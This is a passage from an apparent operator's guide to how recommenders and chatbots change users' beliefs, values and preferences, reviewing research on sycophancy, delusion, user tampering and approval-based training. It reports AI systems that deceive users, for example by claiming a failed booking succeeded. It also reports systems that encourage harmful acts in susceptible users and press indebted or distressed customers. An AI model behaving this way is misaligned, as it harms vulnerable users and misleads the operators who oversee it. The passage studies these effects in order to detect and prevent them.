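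Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for evidence on this objection in the same 19 users' chats. They estimated how much each delusional message raised the odds of further ones from either side, and how quickly that influence faded. A statistical model in which the chatbot could influence the user fitted the conversations better than one in which it could not. With 390,447 messages, even a weak link would pass that test, so the size of the influence is more informative:

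- Users had a strong effect on the chatbot's next message, but it faded almost at once.
- The chatbot's effect on users was weaker at first and lasted longer. On average it raised the odds of a delusional message by about 46%, which would turn a 5% chance into about 7%.
- The chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest effect on its later ones, roughly tripling the odds on average.

The order of messages does not prove cause. A manic episode that builds over an evening could make both sides' messages more delusional in turn, and the chatbot may seem to influence itself partly because the conversation stays on one topic. Mehta and colleagues could not ethically run the experiment that would establish cause. Their results are more consistent with a chatbot prolonging delusions than merely echoing them, but they do not show how many delusions chatbots start.

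The objection that illness comes first matters less to an operator than it may seem to, because the person is still a user and a chatbot that keeps a delusion going for weeks can make it worse. Mehta and colleagues suggest testing both whether a chatbot avoids endorsing false beliefs and whether it can recover after endorsing one. Flat contradiction often doesn't work on delusions, so recovery takes more than a correction. Partial corrections have problems too. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), which examined how OpenAI models responded in such conversations, one reviewer noted that GPT-5 consistently challenged false claims but often began with a remark that seemed to validate them.

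### Advice about other people

A user can also become too certain of being right in an ordinary quarrel. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The community had judged the writer to be in the wrong in all of these posts, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

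In the most realistic experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned each person a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. On 7-point scales, people whose chatbot endorsed them rated themselves about 1 point more "in the right" than the others did, and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in two experiments in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in somebody else's dispute. Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. Half of those whose chatbot had endorsed them apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the others.

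The agreeable replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may be why people who read them wanted less to make amends. Making the replies warmer or more machine-like did not change their effect on people's judgement. Telling people that the advice came from an AI did not change that effect either, although they trusted the advice less. An operator therefore can't expect a drier tone or an "AI-generated" label to solve the problem.

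The experiments had no neutral chatbot, because participants tended to read neutral replies as agreement. The 1-point gap combines the effect of being endorsed with that of being criticised, so it does not measure the difference between using a chatbot and using none. In the imagined disputes, outsiders had judged the person to be wrong, so growing more certain of being right was an error by that standard, but nobody established who was right in the live chats. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions straight after the conversation and did not check whether anyone later apologised in person.

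Participants also rated the endorsing replies as better and were 13% more willing to return for similar advice. These results add experimental evidence for the pattern in Claude users' thumbs-up ratings.

### Suggested text

A writing assistant can influence people just by suggesting their next few words, which they can accept, edit or ignore. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant configured to favour one side. The assistant shifted the opinions expressed in their posts and also their own opinions, as measured in a survey afterwards.

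Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues published a larger test in *Science Advances* in March 2026. In two experiments with 2,582 people, writers' attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?* The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing in schools and votes for people with felony convictions. The information scientist Mor Naaman says in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* that few people realise this is happening. Participants' attitudes still shifted when Williams-Ceci and colleagues told them about the assistant's bias, whether before or after they wrote.

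There is more than one possible reason why opinions follow the text. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests that people who rely on an assistant may think more passively and so become more open to its biases. The suggestions may also supply arguments the writer had not considered, which would be closer to informing than manipulating. The form of the suggestions probably matters too. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a study of single-word suggestions, cites earlier evidence that longer ones may have more influence on the opinions people express.

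The researchers in these experiments biased the assistants on purpose, but a commercial assistant can be biased without anyone intending it. *IssueBench* (2025) used millions of realistic writing requests to measure how models present political issues. The leading models of the time had consistent biases on many issues, including some that divide political parties. An ordinary model may be less biased than one instructed to take a side, so the experiments show that assistants can influence users but not how much they do in ordinary use. An operator would have to measure its own assistant's bias on each issue. Many people are exposed, since such assistants already appear in Gmail, Google Docs and social media, as Williams-Ceci points out in PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

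Assisted writing can mislead readers as well. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) examines how AI assistance changes readers' impressions of writers and their opinions. For example, if a parent uses an assistant to write to the council about traffic outside the school, and the letter comes out angrier than the parent is, the council will misjudge the parent's opinion even if that opinion hasn't changed.

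### Attachment

Users may also come to depend on a chatbot emotionally or let it replace human company. The best evidence is a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. They did not randomly assign how long people talked, so the evidence on duration is correlational.

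| Comparison | What made the groups differ | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent with voice or text | Random assignment | 5.6 minutes a day with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging one, against 4.4 with text |
| Well-being with voice or text, adjusted for time spent | Random assignment, then a statistical adjustment | Slightly less loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use with voice |
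| Longer or shorter daily use | The participants' own choices and circumstances | More loneliness, dependence and problematic use, and less time with other people, among heavier users |
| Start and end of the trial | Four weeks passed | Slightly less loneliness and slightly less socialising |

Only the first row is a straightforward experimental result. The second is weaker than it looks. Using voice made people talk for longer, so comparing voice and text users who talked for the same time may mean comparing different kinds of people. The differences were also small. On loneliness they were at most 0.04 points on a 1-to-4 scale, or about 0.05 SD.

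The third row attracts the most attention and is the hardest to interpret. Fang and colleagues took account of how lonely people were at the start, but someone whose relationship ended in the second week might both talk to ChatGPT more and finish the month lonelier. To find out whether heavy use causes loneliness, an operator would have to randomise something that changes how much people use the product, such as a daily limit. Holidays or the season could explain the changes in the fourth row, because there was no group without a chatbot for comparison.

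In the trial, people disclosed more about themselves to the text chatbot than to the more human-sounding voice chatbot, and the text chatbot gave more empathetic replies. One possible reason is that people can type private things in public places. These results challenge the common assumption that a more human-sounding chatbot produces more emotional conversations. An operator that assumed only voice products carried a risk of attachment would overlook the users of its text products.

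Average use in the trial was only 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28. By contrast, some people in Moore and colleagues' study exchanged tens of thousands of messages over a few months. In those logs, conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. After a user expressed such interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express it in return within the next three messages. Affectionate replies may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may invite such replies. A trial of light users can't show which explanation is right, and its small average effects are weak evidence about the people most at risk.

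### Sameness across users and retraining

Assisted writing may become more alike across a whole population even when each piece looks fine on its own. Suppose parents writing to the council about the school run have ten possible main reasons, all equally common. Two letters picked at random then share a reason 10% of the time. If an assistant always suggests child safety and 40% of writers accept the suggestion, the figure rises to about 24%.

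How similar users' texts become depends on the assistant. *When Stereotypes GTG* cites an experiment by Padmakumar and He in which the similarity of people's essays varied with how diverse the model's suggestions were. Users may also converge on a particular culture's style. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) reports that writers with AI suggestions moved towards Western styles. An operator that measures only whether people accept suggestions would miss both effects. To detect them, it should compare texts across users, including users from different countries.

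Sameness could then feed back into later models, because text that people write with an assistant becomes training data. As with recommenders, this makes matters worse if the model exaggerates whichever side is more common. Suppose 55% of residents want to close the street outside the school to cars, and 40% of letters follow the assistant's suggestion. If the model suggests each side as often as that side appears in its training data, repeated retraining leaves the share of letters in favour at 55%. If it exaggerates the more common side, as the ranker with k = 2 did in the previous section, the share rises but levels off at about 62%, because the other 60% of letters still reflect what residents think.

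The co-writing experiments suggest that residents' opinions might change. If opinions also move a little towards the letters in each round, and nothing else pulls them back, the share in the example keeps climbing towards 100% instead of stopping at 62%. Qiu, He and colleagues named this kind of worry in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025). The experiments cover only one part of such a loop, the shift in a writer's views after a short task. They do not show that the shift lasts until the next model is trained, and in real life news, friends and opponents pull opinions in other directions. As with recommenders, labelling machine-made text and keeping enough unassisted writing in the training data can weaken the loop.

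## Checking whether the training objective rewards changing the user

Feedback loops can change people even when a system only predicts the next click and does no planning. A training objective can make this worse by rewarding the change. If a user with different tastes would click or approve more, a system that changes those tastes gets a higher reward. An operator can often spot this incentive without running the system, by comparing the reward for changing a user with the reward for leaving them alone.

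### How the horizon changes the best strategy

Suppose a feed is rewarded for engagement and can show a user calm or sensational posts. Calm posts earn 0.5 per step. Sensational posts earn 0.4 in the first step, but they change the user's taste, so they earn 0.8 in every later step. The horizon is the number of steps whose rewards count in training.

| Horizon | Calm | Sensational | Gain from changing the user |
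|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| 2 steps | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 5 steps | 2.5 | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| 20 steps | 10.0 | 15.6 | 5.6 |

A system that counts only the next step has no incentive to change this user, because the benefit comes later. Over H steps, changing the user gains 0.3H − 0.4. With a horizon of five steps, the operator would have to subtract a one-off penalty of more than 1.1 to make calm posts the better choice, and a penalty that size would be far too small for twenty steps. Some systems have no fixed horizon but discount the future, counting each step as a fraction γ of the one before. In this example, changing the user increases the total discounted reward whenever γ is above 0.25, so even heavy discounting may leave the incentive in place.

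In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study a simple model in which a user can change once and never change back. They prove that if the system earns a higher average reward from the changed user than it could by leaving the user alone, then changing the user is the best strategy once the horizon is long enough.

Shortening the horizon does not solve the problem, because some harmful influence increases engagement immediately. Suppose calm posts get an engagement score of 0.5 at every step, while clickbait gets 0.6 at first but disappoints users, who then engage at only 0.3 with everything they see. A system that optimises for one step picks clickbait, while one that optimises for five steps picks calm posts, because they total 2.5 and clickbait totals 1.8. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's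 reasons for exploring longer horizons.

Developers continue to work on optimizing recommenders over longer horizons. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) describes a recommender that was trained on the discounted reward of a whole session and did better on estimated long-term value than recommenders trained to predict single actions. This estimate cannot show whether later recommendations did well because they suited the user or because earlier ones had changed the user.

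The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, describes a recommender that learns by trial and error from live users' feedback. This training raised time spent in the app by about 0.3%. According to the report, real feedback directly reflects what users prefer, so it reduces reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing what the designers wanted. Real feedback avoids the errors of a model that imitates users, but it does not prevent a system from changing the preferences behind the feedback.

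### How a short-sighted system can acquire a long horizon

A recommender can predict clicks more accurately by learning more about its users or by making them easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) names the second route auto-induced distributional shift, meaning a change in the data a system receives that is caused by the system's own outputs. The incentive to cause such a shift is hidden if the system behaves as though the incentive did not exist, as a short-sighted system normally does. Changing the training method can reveal the incentive even if the system is scored the same way.

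Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which a program plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round. A program that counts only the current round should never cooperate, and with simple training the programs almost never did. The researchers then added an outer loop that trained many programs and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each program still counted only the current round, but those that happened to cooperate scored better and were kept, so cooperation often spread. Another common algorithm kept cooperating in three of five runs without the outer loop. Its current move tended to match its last one, so cooperating appeared to earn more points than it did.

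On a simulated news site, the outer loop made users' interests drift faster and further, but only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Krueger and colleagues also tried moving each program between copies of its environment so that it would not benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the small tests but failed on the news site.

A company can create an outer loop without special software. If its staff try twenty rankers and keep the one with the highest engagement after three months, they select for anything that raises engagement over three months, including changes in users' tastes. X's published formula adds up predicted reactions to a single post, so it looks short-sighted, but whether the whole process is short-sighted also depends on how X's staff judge a new set of weights.

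### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied recommenders that learn by trial and error to maximise reward over time. They drew a causal diagram in which a recommendation affects the user's opinions, the opinions affect later clicks, and the clicks determine the reward. In their terms, a recommender can learn user tampering if influencing users' opinions raises its expected reward. It exploits user tampering if it makes at least one recommendation that it would not have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on preferences.

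The simulated recommender showed a user 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. Each article from the opposing side made the user more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. Showing an opposing article instead of a left-wing one therefore reduced expected clicks by about 0.3 at first, but could help raise expected clicks on every later left-wing article by up to 0.35.

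The recommender learned to identify the user's leaning in roughly the first quarter of the session. It then showed left-wing users mainly right-wing articles, and in the second half mainly left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It did not use this strategy on the centrist user, whom its articles did not polarise.

The experiment shows that an algorithm can find and use a polarising effect, but it doesn't show that real readers respond this way, because the researchers built polarisation into the simulated users. A much simpler recommender, which chose at random for ten articles and then stayed with the most successful source, earned a similar reward. An operator might therefore lose little reward by ruling out tampering. However, repeated training runs kept settling on the harmful strategy, so training alone does not find the harmless one.

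An operator could also use the definition of exploitation to test a recommender by training it twice in simulation, once on users whose tastes respond to what they see and once on users whose tastes stay fixed. If the two versions recommend different things, some of the first version's recommendations depend on its ability to change users' tastes.

### Estimating and penalising preference shifts

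An operator that wants to check its own product needs simulated users who resemble its real ones. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed learning them from past records:

1. A neural network reads what each user saw and chose, and estimates the user's current preferences. A fixed formula turns these into a probability of choosing each item. Training adjusts the network until the probabilities match the real choices.
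2. The operator simulates users under a new recommender. The network estimates a user's preferences, the simulation draws a choice, and that choice joins the user's history for the next round.
3. The operator repeats the simulation with a recommender that shows random items. The resulting drift stands in for "natural" preference change.
4. The operator works out how well the new recommender's items would suit three versions of each user: the person they have become, the person they were at the start, and the person they would have become with random items.

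The penalised objective adds the three scores together. A recommender that turns people into fans of something they used to dislike does well on the first score and badly on the other two.

| Score | Short-sighted | Long horizon | Long horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement under current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Under initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Under natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
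| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but it did so by recommending items that would have had no value to the users as they were at the start. The short-sighted recommender pushed users in the same direction, though less strongly. Adding the penalty reduced engagement by 30%, which Carroll and colleagues call slight, though few companies would agree. The researchers trained the penalised recommender on the same three scores they used to judge it, which makes its high total less impressive.

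These figures come from an idealised test in which the researchers knew their simulated users' true preferences. When they used the learned user model instead to evaluate the unpenalised long-horizon recommender, its total rose from 6.33 to 8.91. The penalised recommender still ranked higher, but the harmful one looked safer than it was.

The study used only simulated users, whom the researchers designed to be more predictable when they held certain tastes, and this gave the recommender an incentive to shift users toward those tastes. With real people, an operator can check whether the model predicts clicks but not whether it correctly infers the preferences behind them. The model must also predict how people will react to a recommender they have never used, so it needs records from many different recommenders. A random feed is only a rough substitute for no feed, since a year of random posts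 would change people too.

Another approach removes the incentive to change the user's preferences instead of penalising the change. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) treat preferences as "delicate", meaning that it is hard to specify what they should be and that deliberately influencing them can easily do harm. They calculate the reward as if the user's preferences had developed the way they would have after some default action. In the earlier example, sensational posts would then earn 0.4 at every step, or 2.0 over five steps, and calm posts would earn more over any number of steps, with no penalty to tune.

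This method also needs a user model, because experiments generally cannot measure such a reward more than one step ahead. It removes only the incentive to change people, so the system may still change them as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues must therefore assume that preferences are "stable", meaning that unplanned influence is unlikely to do harm. Retraining loops can narrow people's interests without any planning, which is a reason to doubt that assumption.

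### When the reward is approval

Chatbot training often rewards single replies, but this can still teach a chatbot to win approval by exploiting a weakness that the user already has. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with small models of the time, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Other language models played the users and rated the replies, and the researchers repeatedly trained the chatbot on the results. In simulated therapy conversations, the chatbot learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal, because those users rated encouragement highly. In another setting, where a booking tool always failed, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through, which users could not check.

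The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users respond well to harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from hints about their character and encouraged them, while giving everyone else proper advice. To see why, suppose that good advice is rated +1 by most users and 0 by the susceptible 2%, while encouragement is rated −1 by most and +1 by the susceptible. The average rating is then 0.98 if everyone gets good advice, −0.96 if everyone gets encouragement, and 1.00 if each group gets the reply it prefers. Tailoring raises the average by only 0.02 over good advice for everyone, so an operator that watches the average would hardly notice it.

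Two remedies had limited success. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful therapy replies, although it improved the chatbot's results on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying and began talking users out of booking.

This experiment is now mainly of historical interest. The models were weak by today's standards, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward bad behaviour. It showed that training can teach a model to find and exploit a small susceptible group, but not how often this happens with real users.

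Later work tested approval training on real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's chatbot partly to earn "Love" reactions, heart symbols that users put on about one reply in a thousand. The rewards for helpfulness and safety had weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Adding a reward for hearts with a weight of 0.1 raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% in a live test, and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%, or roughly 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell. The replies became more "positive and bubbly", and with too much weight on hearts the chatbot kept signing off with "Bye! Sending Love!" The model that predicted hearts also gave lower scores to some justified refusals.

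The study shows that training on approval alters a real product's behaviour, but nobody measured whether the users themselves changed. It also shows how the choice of reward can introduce a longer horizon. The chatbot was trained to please people in single replies, but Han and colleagues chose hearts as the reward partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to return in their second week.

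*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes two stages of training at which approval can reward flattery. In the first, a reward model learns from people's judgements, and if people prefer agreeable answers, it inherits that bias. In the second, the chatbot learns to maximise the reward model's score, and harder optimisation may increase agreement more than truthfulness, even though the reward model stays the same. An operator that checks only the reward model could therefore miss how far a small bias has grown. *Position* (2026), which calls for models optimised for people's well-being, attributes the flattery to the short period over which people judge replies, since affirmation tends to score well at first. The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is consistent with this account.

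Models can also target vulnerable people without any training on those people's ratings. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) tested 15 assistants that were given a commercial goal, such as selling a more expensive option. Nine open-source models pushed the goal in 54.1% of replies when it was stated openly, compared with 13.9% when they were given no goal. They exploited customers who mentioned distress 6.7 percentage points more often than matched customers who did not, and those short of money 10.4 points more often. Customers who knew little about the product fared slightly better than their matches, so the models were not simply exploiting ignorance. One recent model, GPT-6.1 Sol, pushed the goal in at most 2.1% of replies, so such targeting is avoidable. With most of the models tested, however, an operator that asks only for more sales could unintentionally get an assistant that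 presses hardest on people in debt.

### Which version of the user should count

Every method so far compares the changed user with some other version of the same person. But people's preferences change anyway, and it is unclear which version's preferences should take priority. In an example from the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant has to choose which request to follow. An assistant that maximises her future satisfaction might do something worse and soothe her worries about her health until she is content to eat badly.

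The calm and sensational posts show how much depends on the choice. Over five steps, and assuming that the user's taste would not have changed without the sensational posts, the totals are:

| Whose judgement counts | Calm | Sensational | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user at each moment | 2.5 | 3.6 | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The user at the end | 2.5 | 4.0 | Ignores what the user wanted before the change |
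| The user at the start | 2.5 | 2.0 | Locks in tastes that the user might have outgrown |
| The user as they would have been without the system | 2.5 | 2.0 | Requires a guess about that person, and gives no credit for helping people improve on it |

In current systems, this choice is implicit. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained on total engagement resemble the first row, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. Chatbot training on human ratings is closer to the second row, because people judge a reply after it has affected them.

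Deferring to the user's initial preferences can fail badly, even though it seems the safest option. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, but who would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that followed his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

Their paper compares eight answers. One is to pick an ideal version of the user and serve that, which means someone at the company decides what people ought to want. Another allows the system to act only if every version of the user would find the result at least as good as having no system. A maths tutor could pass this test, since pupils are likely to approve both before and after they learn. A political feed that changes people's views probably could not, because they would judge the result differently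 before and after the change. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight either permits objectionable influence or is so strict that it often rules out any action. They remain cautiously hopeful, because people manage to help one another without having solved this problem.

One way forward is to consider which kind of preference changes. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) distinguishes passing wants, practical goals, commitments that are part of a person's identity, and lasting values. It proposes judging a system by how it affects all of these over time, including whether people endorse the changes on reflection. On this view, Alice's craving and her plan to eat healthily need not count equally. But Alice may sincerely endorse a change that the assistant talked her into. Kanwal and Tran also point out that asking people what they prefer can shape their answer.

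The cause of a change in people's answers also matters. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) suggests weighting some data more heavily when people have legitimately changed their minds, and using noise-tolerant training methods when their answers fluctuate. If the operator's own system caused the change, giving more weight to recent answers would reinforce it.

None of these answers works as the only objective, but an operator can use them together to spot problems. The operator can score a new recommender by the user's starting, natural and current preferences, and should keep the three scores separate because adding them can let a large gain on one hide a loss on another. If the recommender scores well on all three, it hardly matters which preferences the operator uses. If it scores well only by the changed user's current preferences, people at the company should decide whether the change is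 acceptable before they train the system to produce it.

### Questions to ask of any objective

An operator can examine a proposed objective with four questions:

- Over what period do rewards count? The answer has to cover the whole process, including how staff choose between models and whether they picked the reward for its link with return visits.
- Who supplies the reward, and could a changed or misled person give a higher one? Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the paid raters who judge it, so it can learn tricks that work on most of them but cannot target one rater's weaknesses. Users who rate their own conversations reveal much more. It also matters whether the person giving the rating can see what happened, such as whether a booking went through.
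- What does the model know about each user? This includes profiles, stored memories and hints in the conversation. Deleting a label such as "vulnerable" is not enough, because the chatbot in the 2% experiment still found its targets when their descriptions did not call them gullible.
- Can the model act on what it knows? A news site with one front page for everybody can influence its readers but cannot single out a few of them. A personalised feed or chatbot can. To find out whether it does, an operator can change one detail about an otherwise identical user, such as a mention of debt, and compare what the system shows or says.

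## Choosing measures of what users believe, value and regret

An operator that has examined its objective knows which changes in users would raise the reward, but it has to measure something other than the reward to find out whether those changes occur. Engagement is a poor warning sign because successful influence often raises it, as in the earlier example of sensational posts.

In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active US users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and made political opinions more conservative. Staff who looked only at engagement would have considered this a success and missed the change in opinions.

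Engagement can also rise alongside an influence that most people would welcome. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 people for six months. On average, the rankings slightly reduced hostility between supporters of the two US parties, increased time on X by 0.32 minutes a day and cut time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes. A rise or fall in engagement is therefore poor evidence of whether an influence is good or bad.

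Researchers distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from behaviour, from stated preferences, which people report when asked. Two audits of X compared them.

### What Twitter users said about individual posts

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a February 2023 study of 806 Twitter (now X) users who were recruited to install a browser extension. The extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and hid them from view. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. They said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one, what emotions it expressed and how it made them feel. If a tweet was political, they also said how they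 felt about each political side after reading it.

| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 SD (+0.75 for political tweets) |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 SD (+0.37 for political tweets) |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 SD |
| Author's hostility to political opponents | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 SD |
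| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 SD |
| Wanting to see such tweets | +0.06 SD (−0.18 for political tweets) |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the engagement-based timeline. Users' behaviour therefore didn't match their judgement of political tweets, although they slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall. These effects are reactions to single tweets just after reading, so they can't be compared directly with the much smaller effects that researchers find on general attitudes after months of use.

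Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline from the ten tweets that each person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's opponents and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on opponents were about as common as in Twitter's timeline. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by Twitter's ranking, so a platform with a larger supply might find more civil tweets from opponents. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile one, the timeline became much less hostile without showing people more tweets from their own side.

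The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. The ranker also influenced the chronological timeline, because people often follow accounts that the ranker has shown them.

### Users' values and the posts X amplified

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked users about their general values instead of single posts. They surveyed 715 US users of X in September and October 2024 on 19 basic values, including caring, tradition and security. They also collected each person's "For You" feed and posts from the accounts that person followed. A language model labelled the values in each post, using a method from *Whose Values?* (2025) that allows for disagreement among readers about what a post expresses.

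The researchers estimated how much more or less likely X was to promote a post into "For You" if it expressed a given value. They then ranked the values by how strongly X promoted them and compared that ranking with each user's own. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are the same, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means there is no relation between them.

| Compared with users' stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
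|---|---|---|
| Posts from followed accounts | about 0.30 | about 0.30 |
| Posts X amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Posts X amplified, second study | −0.199 | 0.037 |
| Posts users liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts users reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts users replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

Across all users, the correlation between their values and those in amplified posts was −0.150. This is weak, so the posts X amplified were closer to being unrelated to users' values than opposed to them. But users had chosen to follow accounts that broadly matched their values, and X's ranking removed that match.

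Epstein and colleagues think replies may explain the loss. Likes and reposts matched people's values, but people also reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of recorded engagement, yet in X's 2023 documentation a predicted reply had up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If Democrats often argue with posts that offend their values, the ranker learns to show them more such posts, which leads to more arguing.

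The evidence for this explanation is much weaker than the evidence for the mismatch. The personal engagement data contain 961 labelled events from 149 people. If 6.8% of those events were replies, the result is based on about 65 replies. Nobody has tested the mechanism experimentally. The party difference could also arise without any replies. X promoted posts that expressed tradition, security and obedience to rules, and demoted posts that expressed caring. If it did so for everybody, people who value caring above obedience would get a worse match.

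X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, gave some support to the replies explanation in a response quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). Bier called the reply predictor the largest contributor to "ragebait", posts that provoke anger to attract attention. Bier also said that X had since boosted predicted replies to friends' posts fifteenfold, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The audit therefore describes an earlier version of the feed. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) overstates the study's findings when it says that people engage more with content they disagree with, since the figures for likes and reposts don't fit that claim.

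Users did not notice most of the mismatch. When asked which values they thought X amplified, users from both parties described a feed that matched their own values better than the real one did. An operator that only asked people whether their feed reflected their values would have missed the problem.

### Whether stated preferences are truer than behaviour

Economists often trust what people do more than what they say. People give up nothing by answering a survey, and they may choose the answer that makes them look good. Someone who says they want careful political reporting but always opens the celebrity scandal may prefer the scandal.

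Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, tested the effects of recommending news articles based on what people say they would ideally want to read. They trained one model to predict which articles people actually wanted to read and another to predict which they would ideally want to read. They then randomly assigned 6,488 new participants to receive a recommendation from one of the models or a random article. The main analysis covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models would have recommended different articles.

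| Outcome | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it (1–7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading (1–7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent (1–7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again (1–7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |

These results show that enjoyment and feeling better off are separate, so a question about one can't replace a question about the other. But they don't refute the economists, because the only behavioural measure in the table favoured the actual preference, and the measures that favoured the ideal preference were all survey answers. People may have said that the worthy article made them better off for the same reason they said they wanted it.

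The X audit is a better reply to the economists because it compares people's words with several kinds of behaviour. The accounts people followed and the posts they liked and reposted all agreed to some extent with their stated values, which should not happen if those values were only a pose. Their replies did not agree, so an operator has to ask which behaviour it is treating as a preference.

Stated preferences also have faults. Milli and colleagues found that they favour a person's own political side, which is also a risk when feeds are ranked by users' stated values, as *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) proposes. The system can also shape them, as in the example of Alice and her diet. A product change that raises engagement but lowers people's own assessment of it needs investigation, and an operator can investigate without deciding which kind of preference is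 the true one.

### Eight measures and their weaknesses

| Measure | What it catches | How to collect it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Content that people use but don't value | A question about a randomly chosen post or reply | Answers cluster near the top, and novelty inflates early ratings |
| Later regret | Time or decisions that seemed good only at first | A question some days later, such as "Are you glad you took that advice?" | People forget, and those whose tastes have changed may regret nothing |
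| Belief accuracy | False beliefs and misplaced confidence | Questions with settled answers, followed by "How sure are you?" | People look answers up, and the quiz may omit the falsehood that is spreading |
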